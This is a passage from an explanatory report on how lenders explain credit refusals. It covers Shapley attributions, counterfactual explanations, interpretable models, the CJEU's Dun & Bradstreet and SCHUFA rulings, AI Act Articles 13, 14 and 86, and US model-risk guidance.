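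| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |

All four rows are correct calculations for the same refusal by the same model. The notice would list only utilisation with the second reference and only the short history with the third.

Nair and colleagues describe several possible reference points. A common choice is someone with the best or nearly the best value on every factor, though they find a percentile such as the median more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. This shows the applicant the smallest change that would be enough for approval, but the point differs between applicants, so a lender may struggle to explain its choices consistently. The method works with any of these reference points.

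The law gives some guidance on choosing the reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue that it should be close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, one of the CFPB's two example methods uses applicants who barely passed, and applicants learn more from a comparison with the standard they missed than from one with an ideal customer. This argument is convincing, but it leaves more than one possible reference, since the second and third rows of the table both use someone just within the threshold and produce different notices.

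### Grouping the factors

A model may use dozens of related inputs, such as the number of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Listing each one would fill the notice with near-duplicates, so lenders combine them into one factor such as "delinquency". Some inputs also have to be grouped because one is calculated from another. Card utilisation, for example, is the balance divided by the limit. If the attribution calculation replaced the balance but not the utilisation, it would score an applicant whose figures contradict each other.

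Grouping factors can change their ranking even though the model stays the same. Suppose a model adds 6 points only when three factors occur together, so each factor has a Shapley value of 2. If the lender groups two of them and treats the group as one factor, the third factor's value rises to 3, the same as the group's.

A group of features also needs an accurate name. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that a large share for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. A notice that just says "revolving credit" may not be specific enough, but the group's share doesn't justify giving a narrower reason.

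### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

A lender that tries to settle these choices by measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model has to make similar choices about the measure. Shanklin and colleagues break eight such measures down into three parts: which altered applications to compare with the real one, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

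The first part alone can reverse a ranking. Infidelity, one of the eight measures, uses the attribution to predict how far the score will fall when certain factors are removed. It then takes the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual fall, so lower is better. For the refused loan, it can compare the Shapley values with the attribution that counts the joint penalty twice:

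| Attribution (history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries) | Infidelity when removing one factor at a time | Infidelity when removing all four together |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2 | (9.5 − 9.5)² = 0 |
| 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | 0 | (13.5 − 9.5)² = 16 |

The second attribution scores perfectly on one test and much worse on the other. Like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the tests check different claims. One checks predictions about single corrections, and the other checks whether the numbers add up to the whole score.

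Regulation B narrows the choice a little. Because a notice names factors without amounts, a lender should test whether it selected the right factors, not whether every number was exact. The argument for using a reference near the threshold also applies to the test, since the altered applications take their values from the reference. But the law doesn't determine whether to remove factors one at a time or together, the choice that matters in the table. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two parts of the measure, scoring and combining, for future work.

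A lender could abuse this freedom by trying several references, groupings and measures until a factor it would rather not draw attention to drops off the list, and then reporting a good faithfulness score. To prevent this, a lender could settle these choices before it sees the applications and record them with the model version. An inspector could then recalculate the reasons as well as the score.

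### Tests of the tools

The best-known test of commercial explanation tools dates from 2022. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University applied tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, to credit models of varying complexity. Among other things, they examined whether the factors a tool identified affected the model's predictions. Some tools identified important factors reliably, but none was best in every test, and the results depended on how people used them. These tools and models are now several years old, so the study is better evidence that lenders need to test their tools than of how well current ones perform.

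Sudjianto and Burakov ran a more specific test in October 2026. Sudjianto also helped develop the Wells Fargo method. In each of five runs, the two researchers simulated 300,000 credit files, using a formula for default risk that they had written, so they knew the right answer. They trained a model made of many small decision trees and set it to refuse the riskiest 20%. For 400 refused applicants in each run, they computed Baseline Shapley values for six groups of factors, averaged over 50 reference applicants who had narrowly passed.

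Using the same references, the trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of refused applicants. With the model unchanged, switching the references from a random sample of applicants who had narrowly passed to the narrow passers most similar to the refused applicant changed the leading reason for 32%. In this simulation, a defensible choice of references by the lender affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

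One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency, used 53% of the available card limit and had an oldest account of 294 months, more than 24 years. Positive numbers in the table count against the applicant, on the log-odds scale:

| Group of factors | Random narrow passers | Most similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |

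The similar passers used only 27% of their credit limits on average, but they also had delinquencies, so delinquency explained less of the difference. A two-reason notice would list delinquency and the age of the credit file if the comparison used the random passers, and revolving credit and delinquency if it used the similar ones.

The researchers picked this applicant as an extreme case, and the age effect comes from a rule they built into the simulation, in which young files lower the risk at high utilisation. Still, the case exposes a weakness in Regulation B, which doesn't require creditors to say how a factor counted. A creditor could give "length of credit history" as a reason to someone with a 24-year-old account. Almost anyone would take that to mean their history was too short, even though its length counted against them in this comparison.

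### Models simple enough to give exact reasons

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models they can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining complicated models afterwards. For credit, this would mostly mean additive models, in which each factor contributes its own points regardless of the others. Nair and colleagues show that the reasons are easy to calculate for such models. In a linear model, a factor's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference applicant's value. There are no joint effects to divide, so grouping factors can't shift points from one to another.

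Simple models still need a reference, though. The scorecard with payment history and card utilisation was additive, but its leading reason still depended on which average the lender used. "Exact reasons" are therefore exact only for a given comparison.

Evidence is mixed on the usual objection that simple models predict less accurately, which would cost lenders money and lead them to refuse people who would have repaid. Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets in 2015 and found that several complex ones, including random forests, predicted better than logistic regression, the industry's standard simple method. In 2018, a team that included Rudin built an interpretable model for a public challenge set by the credit-scoring company FICO, and reported that it was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with. FICO's data set has only about 10,000 records,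 so a large lender with millions of files might gain more from a complex model.

The loan example shows how using a simpler model can lead a lender to refuse an applicant who should have been accepted. Suppose the lender replaces the joint penalty with 2 points for a short history and 2 for high utilisation. The refused applicant still scores 9.5, and the shares of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 are now the model's points. But an applicant with a short history, a delinquency and several inquiries, who uses little of their card limit, would have scored 5.5 and got the loan under the old model. Under the new one they score 7.5 and are refused. If the joint penalty reflected a real pattern in repayment, this refusal is wrong, even though the model's points explain it exactly.

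Lenders can also keep a few joint effects as separate factors. The original loan model would then have three factors: high utilisation combined with a short history (4 points), delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5). A two-reason notice would list the combination first. For this model, that is clearly better than splitting the 4 points, because it describes what the model scored and points the applicant to the two entries whose correction would reverse the refusal.

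Writing labels in advance for combinations of factors works only while the combinations are few and readable. A lender could do it for ten pairs of factors. But each tree in Sudjianto and Burakov's model can combine up to four factors, and a model may contain hundreds of trees. A lender using such a model would again have to divide joint effects among the factors by a rule that the law doesn't supply.

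## Explaining a decision to the affected person in EU law and the use of counterfactuals

A US creditor can comply with Regulation B by naming a few factors. In the EU, the affected person can ask for an explanation under two laws. The GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone, and Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system. Neither law specifies what the explanation should look like, so most of the guidance comes from a court case about a phone contract.

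### The ten-euro phone contract

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company what data it holds about them. If the company makes fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice gave the leading interpretation of these words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

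An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her creditworthiness as too low. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good. This contradicted the refusal, because she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

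In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it considered the duty fulfilled, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again, and this time the judges had to decide exactly what explanation the company owed her.

Their expert recommended giving CK her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. For the refused loan, a similar disclosure would include the scoring formula and the 80% threshold above which card utilisation counts as high.

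The CJEU requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement. For example, a company can't say it weighted factors equally if a different calculation led to the refusal. Read strictly, the requirement also rules out explaining a complex model through a simplified copy that reaches the same result in another way.

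The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. An applicant who receives "4*hu* + 3*d* + 2.5*q*" has the whole scoring rule but may not understand any of it, and a printout of the event log would be even less intelligible. Companies may attach a formula to an explanation in words, but they can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the model is too complicated.

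The CJEU distinguished explaining a decision from checking the data behind it. People need both the explanation and their own data, which they can obtain under the general right of access in Article 15. If an explanation cites high card utilisation, the person still can't tell from it that the recorded figure was wrong.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets prevented it from disclosing more. A company that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's data must now give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

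The lender in the loan example could therefore give its formula to the authority alone, which could rerun the application and confirm that the explanation matches the model without showing the applicant any weights. This is a reasonable compromise, but the applicant depends on the authority to do the check, and CK had waited years for a public body to enforce a ruling she had already won.

### When a score is itself a decision

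The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had turned CK down, which raises the question of why the credit information company owed her an explanation of an automated decision. The CJEU had addressed this question in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in December 2023, and the judges had paused CK's case to wait for that ruling.

A bank refused an applicant a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

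The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In the case before the Court, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Without this rule, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could have said it had made no decision.

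The Court set no percentage for strong reliance, but a lender's logs can provide evidence of it. Loan officers who approve 4 out of 1,000 applicants whom the score would refuse rely on it strongly, but strong reliance is much harder to argue if they approve 300. In the loan example, the same lender calculates the score and makes the decision, whereas SCHUFA's score passed from one company to another. The Court's reasoning seems to fit a lender whose officers approve whatever its own model recommends, but the ruling doesn't settle this.

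The GDPR may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier to justify fully automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even where a person could make them. The amendments would also let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this to refuse a request from an applicant who wants an explanation in order to sue. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendments are still under negotiation. Kowalski (2026), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reports that a European Parliament committee had yet to decide on them in mid-August 2026.

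### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act lets an affected person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, which for the refused loan is the bank (official text, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). Most of the article's other phrases are open to interpretation. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study for Austria's social affairs ministry, discusses them in detail.

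It isn't clear whether "affected person" includes companies. The study advises deployers to assume that it does, since a small firm may depend on a loan as much as an individual does. The question makes little difference in lending, because the credit entry in Annex III covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons.

The deployer must have taken the decision, which is a problem when a credit agency runs the system and sells the score. A phone company that buys a score may not be a deployer. Hospes and colleagues think the applicant can probably turn to the agency instead, because its score can count as a decision that prepares the final one. Their argument resembles the one in *SCHUFA*.

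The decision must also rest on the system's output. Recital 171, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article omits that word. On the study's reading, it is therefore enough that the output was relevant and played more than a minor part. A loan officer's refusal would be covered if the officer saw the score of 9.5 first, even if the final decision was entirely human, but not if the officer decided afresh without looking at the score.

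Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, excluding those in the annex's second point, which covers critical infrastructure such as power supply. Credit scoring is on the list, but systems for detecting financial fraud are not. The Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski summarises them, treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so a bank can't take its model off the list by adding a human reviewer.

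Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person themselves considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Commentators disagree about whether purely financial harm is enough. Parliament's draft included "socio-economic well-being", but the final text dropped it. Hospes and colleagues think the answer will probably depend on the kind and size of the financial loss. A refused mortgage would then be a stronger case than a refused store card.

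An applicant who meets all these conditions can ask the bank to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". The system's role covers at what stage and for what purpose the bank used it, how much room this left for human judgement and how the officer used that room. The study takes the main elements to include the most important factors, their influence and the input data, but acknowledges that this is disputed. Parliament's draft expressly mentioned input data, while the final article does not, and one commentator would include the influence of each factor only where it was a main element of the decision. The study's reading is better, because under Recital 171 the explanation should help people exercise their rights, and applicants cannot dispute an error in the input data without seeing the data.

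Article 86 sets no deadline for answering a request for an explanation. Hospes and colleagues suggest using the GDPR's deadline of one month, with two more for complex requests. There is also no deadline for making a request, so one could arrive after a lender has deleted its logs.

The right in Article 86 does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception. It also applies only "to the extent that" EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But "to the extent that" suggests that Article 86 fills whatever gaps the other law leaves. On either reading, Article 86 matters most when a person made the final decision,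 because the GDPR's right may not apply then.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it hardly applies in practice. The amended Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces as a continuous text, sets that date for the whole Act except the parts it lists separately. It lists neither Article 86 nor Chapter IX, which contains it. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for everything without a date of its own.

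But two other provisions could hinder an applicant who relied on it today. The first is Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. This article is in the postponed part of the Act, so a bank could argue that no credit-scoring system will legally be high-risk until 2 December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

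Article 111(2), the exemption for systems already on the market, is a bigger obstacle. As worded in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it exempts operators of unchanged systems from everything in the Act except its prohibitions. "Operators" includes deployers, and Mayer Brown (2026) describes the rule in the same way. Every credit model now in use predates the December 2027 cutoff. On this reading, no applicant can yet use Article 86 against a private lender, and applicants may never be able to if the lender keeps an old model unchanged.

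A court could try to avoid this result by reasoning that the recitals present the exemption mainly as a way to give providers more time, and that a bank doesn't need a new technical standard to explain what its loan officer did. That is a sensible reason to apply Article 86 now, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 111(2). The GDPR's right to an explanation has no such exemption for old systems.

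Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. In C-806/24, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that the article covered the company's automatic calculation of fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). Annex III doesn't list the calculation of phone bills, so this case may reveal little about credit. In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither this case nor the other, C-245/25, could succeed on Article 86 yet, and that both had problems besides timing.

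### Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

In paragraph 62 of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the CJEU suggested that the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing the model.

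A counterfactual explanation states a minimal change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model, the method looks for

the *x′* with the smallest distance d(*x*, *x′*) for which *f*(*x′*) = approve

A program can find *x′* from the model's outputs alone by trying many altered applications. Anyone who can run the model can check the result by entering the changed data. An attribution, such as a Shapley value, has no equally simple check.

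In the loan example, reducing card utilisation from 91% to 80% is a counterfactual because it lowers the score to 5.5, below the threshold of 6. Removing only the delinquency lowers the score to 6.5, and removing only the inquiries lowers it to 7, so neither change is a counterfactual.

### Several answers to the same question

Lower utilisation is one of several valid answers. The applicant would also have got the loan with an oldest account of 24 months instead of 14, or with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries, which would bring the score down to 4. None of these explanations contains an unnecessary change, and each would give the applicant a different idea of why the loan was refused.

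The distance measure is supposed to select among the counterfactuals, but the result can depend on the units. If the program measures utilisation as a fraction and account age in months, the required changes are 0.11 and 10, so the counterfactual with lower utilisation is closer. If it uses percentage points and years, the changes are 11 and 0.83, so the one with the older account is closer. Researchers usually scale each factor by how much it varies among applicants, which removes the dependence on units but requires a choice of scale. A lender could abuse that choice just as it could abuse the choice of a reference applicant.

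Giving all three answers would be more informative. This is easy with four yes-or-no features, but a model with 200 features may have thousands of minimal changes, and the lender would again have to choose a few.

### Changes that nobody can make

A counterfactual may describe a change the applicant can't make. Paying off €550 on a card with a €5,000 limit would reduce utilisation from 91% to 80%, but the applicant can only wait for an account to become ten months older, and a genuine late payment stays on the file for years.

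Waiting wouldn't produce the situation in the explanation either, because after ten months the inquiries would also be too old to count. The score would then be 3 instead of 5.5, as in the replay with a fresh credit report. The counterfactual changes one fact and holds the rest fixed, so it is useful for understanding a past decision but less reliable as a forecast.

Software can restrict the search for counterfactuals to changes that people can make, which improves the advice but can hide the most important reason. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data that the company had to disclose. If the model would have accepted CK if she were a man, knowing this would be useless to her as advice but could be very valuable in a discrimination claim. A lender should therefore not leave out a factor just because the applicant can't change it.

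### Explanations that stop being true

Suppose the applicant pays off the €550, but the lender lowers its refusal threshold from 6 to 5 in the meantime. The new score is 5.5, so the lender refuses again. The first explanation was correct for the old version of the model, but the applicant could reasonably feel misled. The lender should state that the explanation applies to the rules in force on the day of the decision.

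Counterfactuals can also vary sharply between similar people. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to exploit this. The changes in the model's counterfactuals looked equally difficult for two groups of people, but after a tiny adjustment to the input data, one group was offered much easier changes. An inspector who checked only the original explanations would miss this disparity.

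### How much of the model they reveal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell regarded limited disclosure as an advantage of their method. A single counterfactual keeps most of the model secret, but the full list may not. Anyone who has the three counterfactuals for the refused loan, and assumes that bad features never help an applicant, can work out the lender's whole decision rule. The lender refuses people who have a short history, high utilisation, and either a delinquency or several inquiries.

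The list doesn't reveal the penalties of 4, 3 and 2.5, but a competitor could copy every decision without them. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker could build close copies of larger models from a limited number of counterfactuals. Lenders can limit how many counterfactuals each person receives, though applicants could still pool theirs. If a lender refuses to give more because of trade secrets, the authority or court can decide whether it must, under the procedure from CK's case.

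A single counterfactual probably does not meet the GDPR standard. Paragraph 61 of the judgment requires an explanation from which the person can understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, adds that the person must understand how the company used those data. An applicant who is told only "You would have got the loan with card utilisation of 80%" does not learn that the lender also counted a late payment, which might be someone else's.

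Paragraph 62 refers to the extent to which a variation would have changed the result, which leaves room for a fuller explanation. The lender could list all four facts and state which changes would have led to approval and which would not. This would probably satisfy the Court for a small model, but for a large one the lender would still need a defensible way to decide which facts and changes to include.

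### When a person also decided

Suppose the model recommends refusing the loan, and the loan officer then notices that the payslips don't match the stated income. With lower utilisation, the model would have recommended approval, but the officer would still have refused, so a counterfactual that is correct for the model would be wrong as an explanation of the decision.

Nobody can rerun the officer's decision with different inputs, so the lender cannot compute a counterfactual for the whole procedure. It could ask the officer what would have changed the outcome, but the answer would be a recollection or a guess. Attributions do not cover the whole procedure either, because they describe only the model's score.

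Article 86 requires the lender to explain the system's role, and for this it needs records of the procedure. Besides the event log and the officer's own note, a written policy can show whether the officer was allowed to disagree, and the override rate can show how often officers actually did. For the refused loan, an explanation that combines these records with counterfactuals might read:

> Our scoring system recommended refusing your application. A loan officer, who was free to disagree, confirmed the refusal five minutes later and recorded no other reason. The system used four facts from your credit report: your oldest account was 14 months old, you were using 91% of your card limit, one payment was 90 days late, and other lenders had checked your file five times in six months. It would have recommended approval if you had used 80% of your limit or less, or if your oldest account had been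 at least 24 months old. It would also have recommended approval if your report had shown neither the late payment nor the five checks, but removing just the late payment or just the checks would not have been enough.

An inspector could verify the second half by replay. The statement that the officer was free to disagree is harder to check. If the records show that officers confirmed all of the last 2,000 recommendations, the statement might be true in theory but misleading.

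### What the consumer groups and the Austrian study want

BEUC and Hospes and colleagues agree that an explanation should help people exercise their rights, but BEUC expects much more from it.

| | BEUC | Hospes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the person receives it | Without having to ask | On request, normally within a month |
| What it contains | The data, how the system used them, and enough information to recognise possible breaches of the AI Act | The main factors and their influence, the input data, the roles of people and the system, and the effects of the decision |
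| What happens if the company thinks no explanation is due | It gives a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time | It explains why Article 86 doesn't apply |
| What should follow | A complaint to the market surveillance authority, if the explanation suggests a breach | The explanation should name a contact for human review |

BEUC wants explanations to reveal problems such as biased data, poor testing or a lack of human oversight. The bank can describe its own oversight, but it may not know how the vendor tested the model or selected the training data. An explanation of one refusal also can't show a pattern of discrimination across many decisions. Authorities with access to the system's documentation are better placed to find such problems, although a good individual explanation could give someone a reason to alert them.

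The Austrian study's list is closer to what a bank can produce from its own records. It also includes a rough account of how the algorithm works and, as a recommendation, who is responsible for it. A bank that followed every suggestion could easily produce an explanation too long to meet the CJEU's requirement of conciseness. The study notes that people need different amounts of detail, so a short letter with the option to ask for more would probably work best.

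BEUC's request that people receive explanations without having to ask is practical, since US creditors already send reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Hospes and colleagues recommend a smaller step. They read Article 26(11) of the AI Act as requiring deployers to tell people about their use of a high-risk system and about the right to an explanation under Article 86. But Article 26 has been postponed until December 2027, so until then it doesn't require the lender to tell an applicant that AI played any role in the refusal.

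## Explanations for the people who operate, oversee and inspect a system

The people who operate, oversee or inspect a credit-scoring system need to know how it behaves across all applicants, whereas a letter to a refused applicant explains only one decision. Under the AI Act, the deployer, here the bank, has to interpret the system's outputs (Article 13). The person overseeing the system, here a loan officer, has to notice when it goes wrong and be able to overrule it (Article 14). Authorities have to judge from the technical documentation whether the system complies (Article 11 and Annex IV). For credit scoring, these three duties and the logging duty all start on 2 December 2027.

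### What each audience must receive

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The vendor's software would fail this test if it displayed only "9.5", without the threshold or a note that higher scores are worse. Most of the information goes into the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights.

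Several items are qualified by "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A vendor whose system has an attribution tool must therefore describe it, but the clause doesn't clearly require a vendor to build one.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26(2), the bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people by their biometric data, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on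 it, but a loan refusal does not require confirmation by a second person.

Technical documentation is for the authorities that assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write it before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Vendors of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity, so an inspector may not see this file until after a complaint.

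For the lender, the main artifacts might look like this:

| Artifact | Main reader | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Bank | A score above 6 means refuse; the vendor tested the model only on people with domestic credit files; officers should decide other cases without the score |
| Error rates by group | Bank, authorities | The share of reliable borrowers whom the model would have refused, for each group |
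| Calibrated uncertainty | Loan officer | The estimated probability of default, and how many similar borrowers it rests on |
| Global feature-effect plot | Loan officer, model-risk team | How the score changes when card utilisation passes 80%, for short and long credit histories |
| Model documentation | Authorities | Why the vendor chose a joint penalty, how it set the threshold, which alternatives it rejected |

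The bank may learn less than the inspector about the system's accuracy for specific groups. The instructions for use must include this information only "when appropriate", while Annex IV lists it among the detailed information for authorities, qualified only by a general "as applicable". A bank that wants these figures should ask for them in its contract.

### Error rates and the errors nobody can count

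Suppose the vendor tests the model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 9,000 repaid. The model would have refused 873 of those 9,000, or 9.7%. Splitting them by group gives a less comfortable picture:

| Group | Repaid their loan | Model would have refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived in the country for over ten years | 8,100 | 648 | 8% |
| Arrived within the past ten years | 900 | 225 | 25% |

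A bank in a city with many recent arrivals would badly underestimate its wrong refusals if it had only the overall figure.

Even the split figures, like the training data, cover only people who received a loan. Once the lender uses the model, it can count defaults among the applicants it approves, but it can't count the applicants it wrongly refuses, and those errors matter most to applicants. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people the model would refuse and see how many repay, but some will default, and few lenders will want to cover those losses.

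### What an average effect can hide

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many cases. The best-known kind is the partial dependence plot. A program sets one factor to a chosen value in every applicant's file, runs the model on all of the files and averages the scores. It then repeats this for other values. For high utilisation, the resulting average effect is

(1/N) × Σ [ *f*(applicant *i* with *u* = 1) − *f*(applicant *i* with *u* = 0) ]

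where N is the number of applicants. In the loan model, the difference in brackets is 4 for anyone with a short credit history and 0 for everyone else. If a quarter of applicants have a short history, the plot shows an effect of 1 point. This is a correct average, but high utilisation doesn't add 1 point for a single applicant. An officer who learned the model from this plot would be wrong about everyone.

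Drawing a separate line for each applicant solves the problem here, because a quarter of the lines rise by 4 and the rest stay flat. This is harder for a model with 200 factors, because 19,900 pairs of factors might interact. A loan officer won't look at a plot for every pair, so the vendor has to choose the few that matter and should record how it chose them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Among borrowers to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% probability of default, about 20% default. An officer can't use the score of 9.5 as a probability until the vendor has compared scores with actual repayments.

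Even a calibrated probability does not show how much data on similar people it is based on. Suppose the model gives two applicants the same 33% probability of default. The first estimate is based on 12,000 similar past borrowers, of whom 4,000 defaulted, and the second on nine, of whom three defaulted. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 32.5% to 34.2% for the first and from about 7% to 70% for the second. The officer has little reason to question the first estimate but good reason to look for further evidence about the second applicant, who might be the newcomer with twenty years of good credit abroad.

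This is probably the most useful number to put on the officer's screen, since it indicates where human judgement could add something. But it depends on what counts as "similar", and a vendor can make the interval look reassuringly narrow by defining similarity broadly. It also doesn't reveal wrong data, so the interval may be very narrow even if the late payment belongs to somebody else.

### US guidance on model risk

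US bank supervisors have dealt with the same problem from the bank's side since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their SR 11-7 guidance. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

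The new text keeps the old one's central idea of "effective challenge", which means that objective experts should examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. They can have the joint penalty removed for everybody, while a loan officer under Article 14 can overrule the model only one case at a time.

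To validate a model, a bank examines whether the model's design makes sense, compares its outputs with real outcomes, and keeps monitoring it in use. The Federal Reserve accepts that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical for some models, and mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives. Feature-effect plots would count as an interpretability measure. Vendors may keep their code and data secret, but a bank should still understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance.

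SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions. The 2026 version weakens this to two general sentences on why documentation is helpful. Annex IV is now much more demanding than that guidance.

The guidance isn't enforceable either. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, although supervisors may act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

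The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so the credit union's hand-edited points table is outside the guidance. The lender's formula is just as short, but it has a statistical basis because the vendor fitted it to 231,000 loan files. The definition also requires a model to be "complex", and it is debatable whether the formula is.

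A bigger difference from the AI Act is what counts as harm. The US guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If the lender wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, it loses a little interest, so a validation team could reasonably treat the error as minor. Annex IV covers risks to fundamental rights and discrimination, so the same refusal should receive more attention under the AI Act. A US bank could validate its model carefully and still pay little attention to the 25% error rate among recent arrivals.

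### The standards on transparency and oversight

European standards are supposed to make Articles 13 and 14 testable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for the standards to include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for assessing compliance. The two main drafts belong to the same series as the logging standard. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed both as under development in July 2026.

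*prEN 18229-2* covers transparency. StandICT.eu, a project that tracks standards, describes it as terms, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market. Older references to this number may mean a different draft, because a DIN project page uses it for one on accuracy and robustness.

*prEN 18229-3*, on human oversight, is further along. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Its table of contents distinguishes reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. For the lender, these could mean checking a sample of last month's refusals, sending a file to an officer when it looks unusual, and having an officer watch decisions as they come in. It also lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on training material, on overload, and on testing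 for automation bias. The clause on testing is especially promising because a test could produce evidence that a training certificate can't.

Under the exceptional measures of October 2025, a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, and CEN-CENELEC will address the comments in the next version. If that happens here, providers will get a standard sooner, but it may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guidance on Article 14, the *Human Oversight Guideline*.

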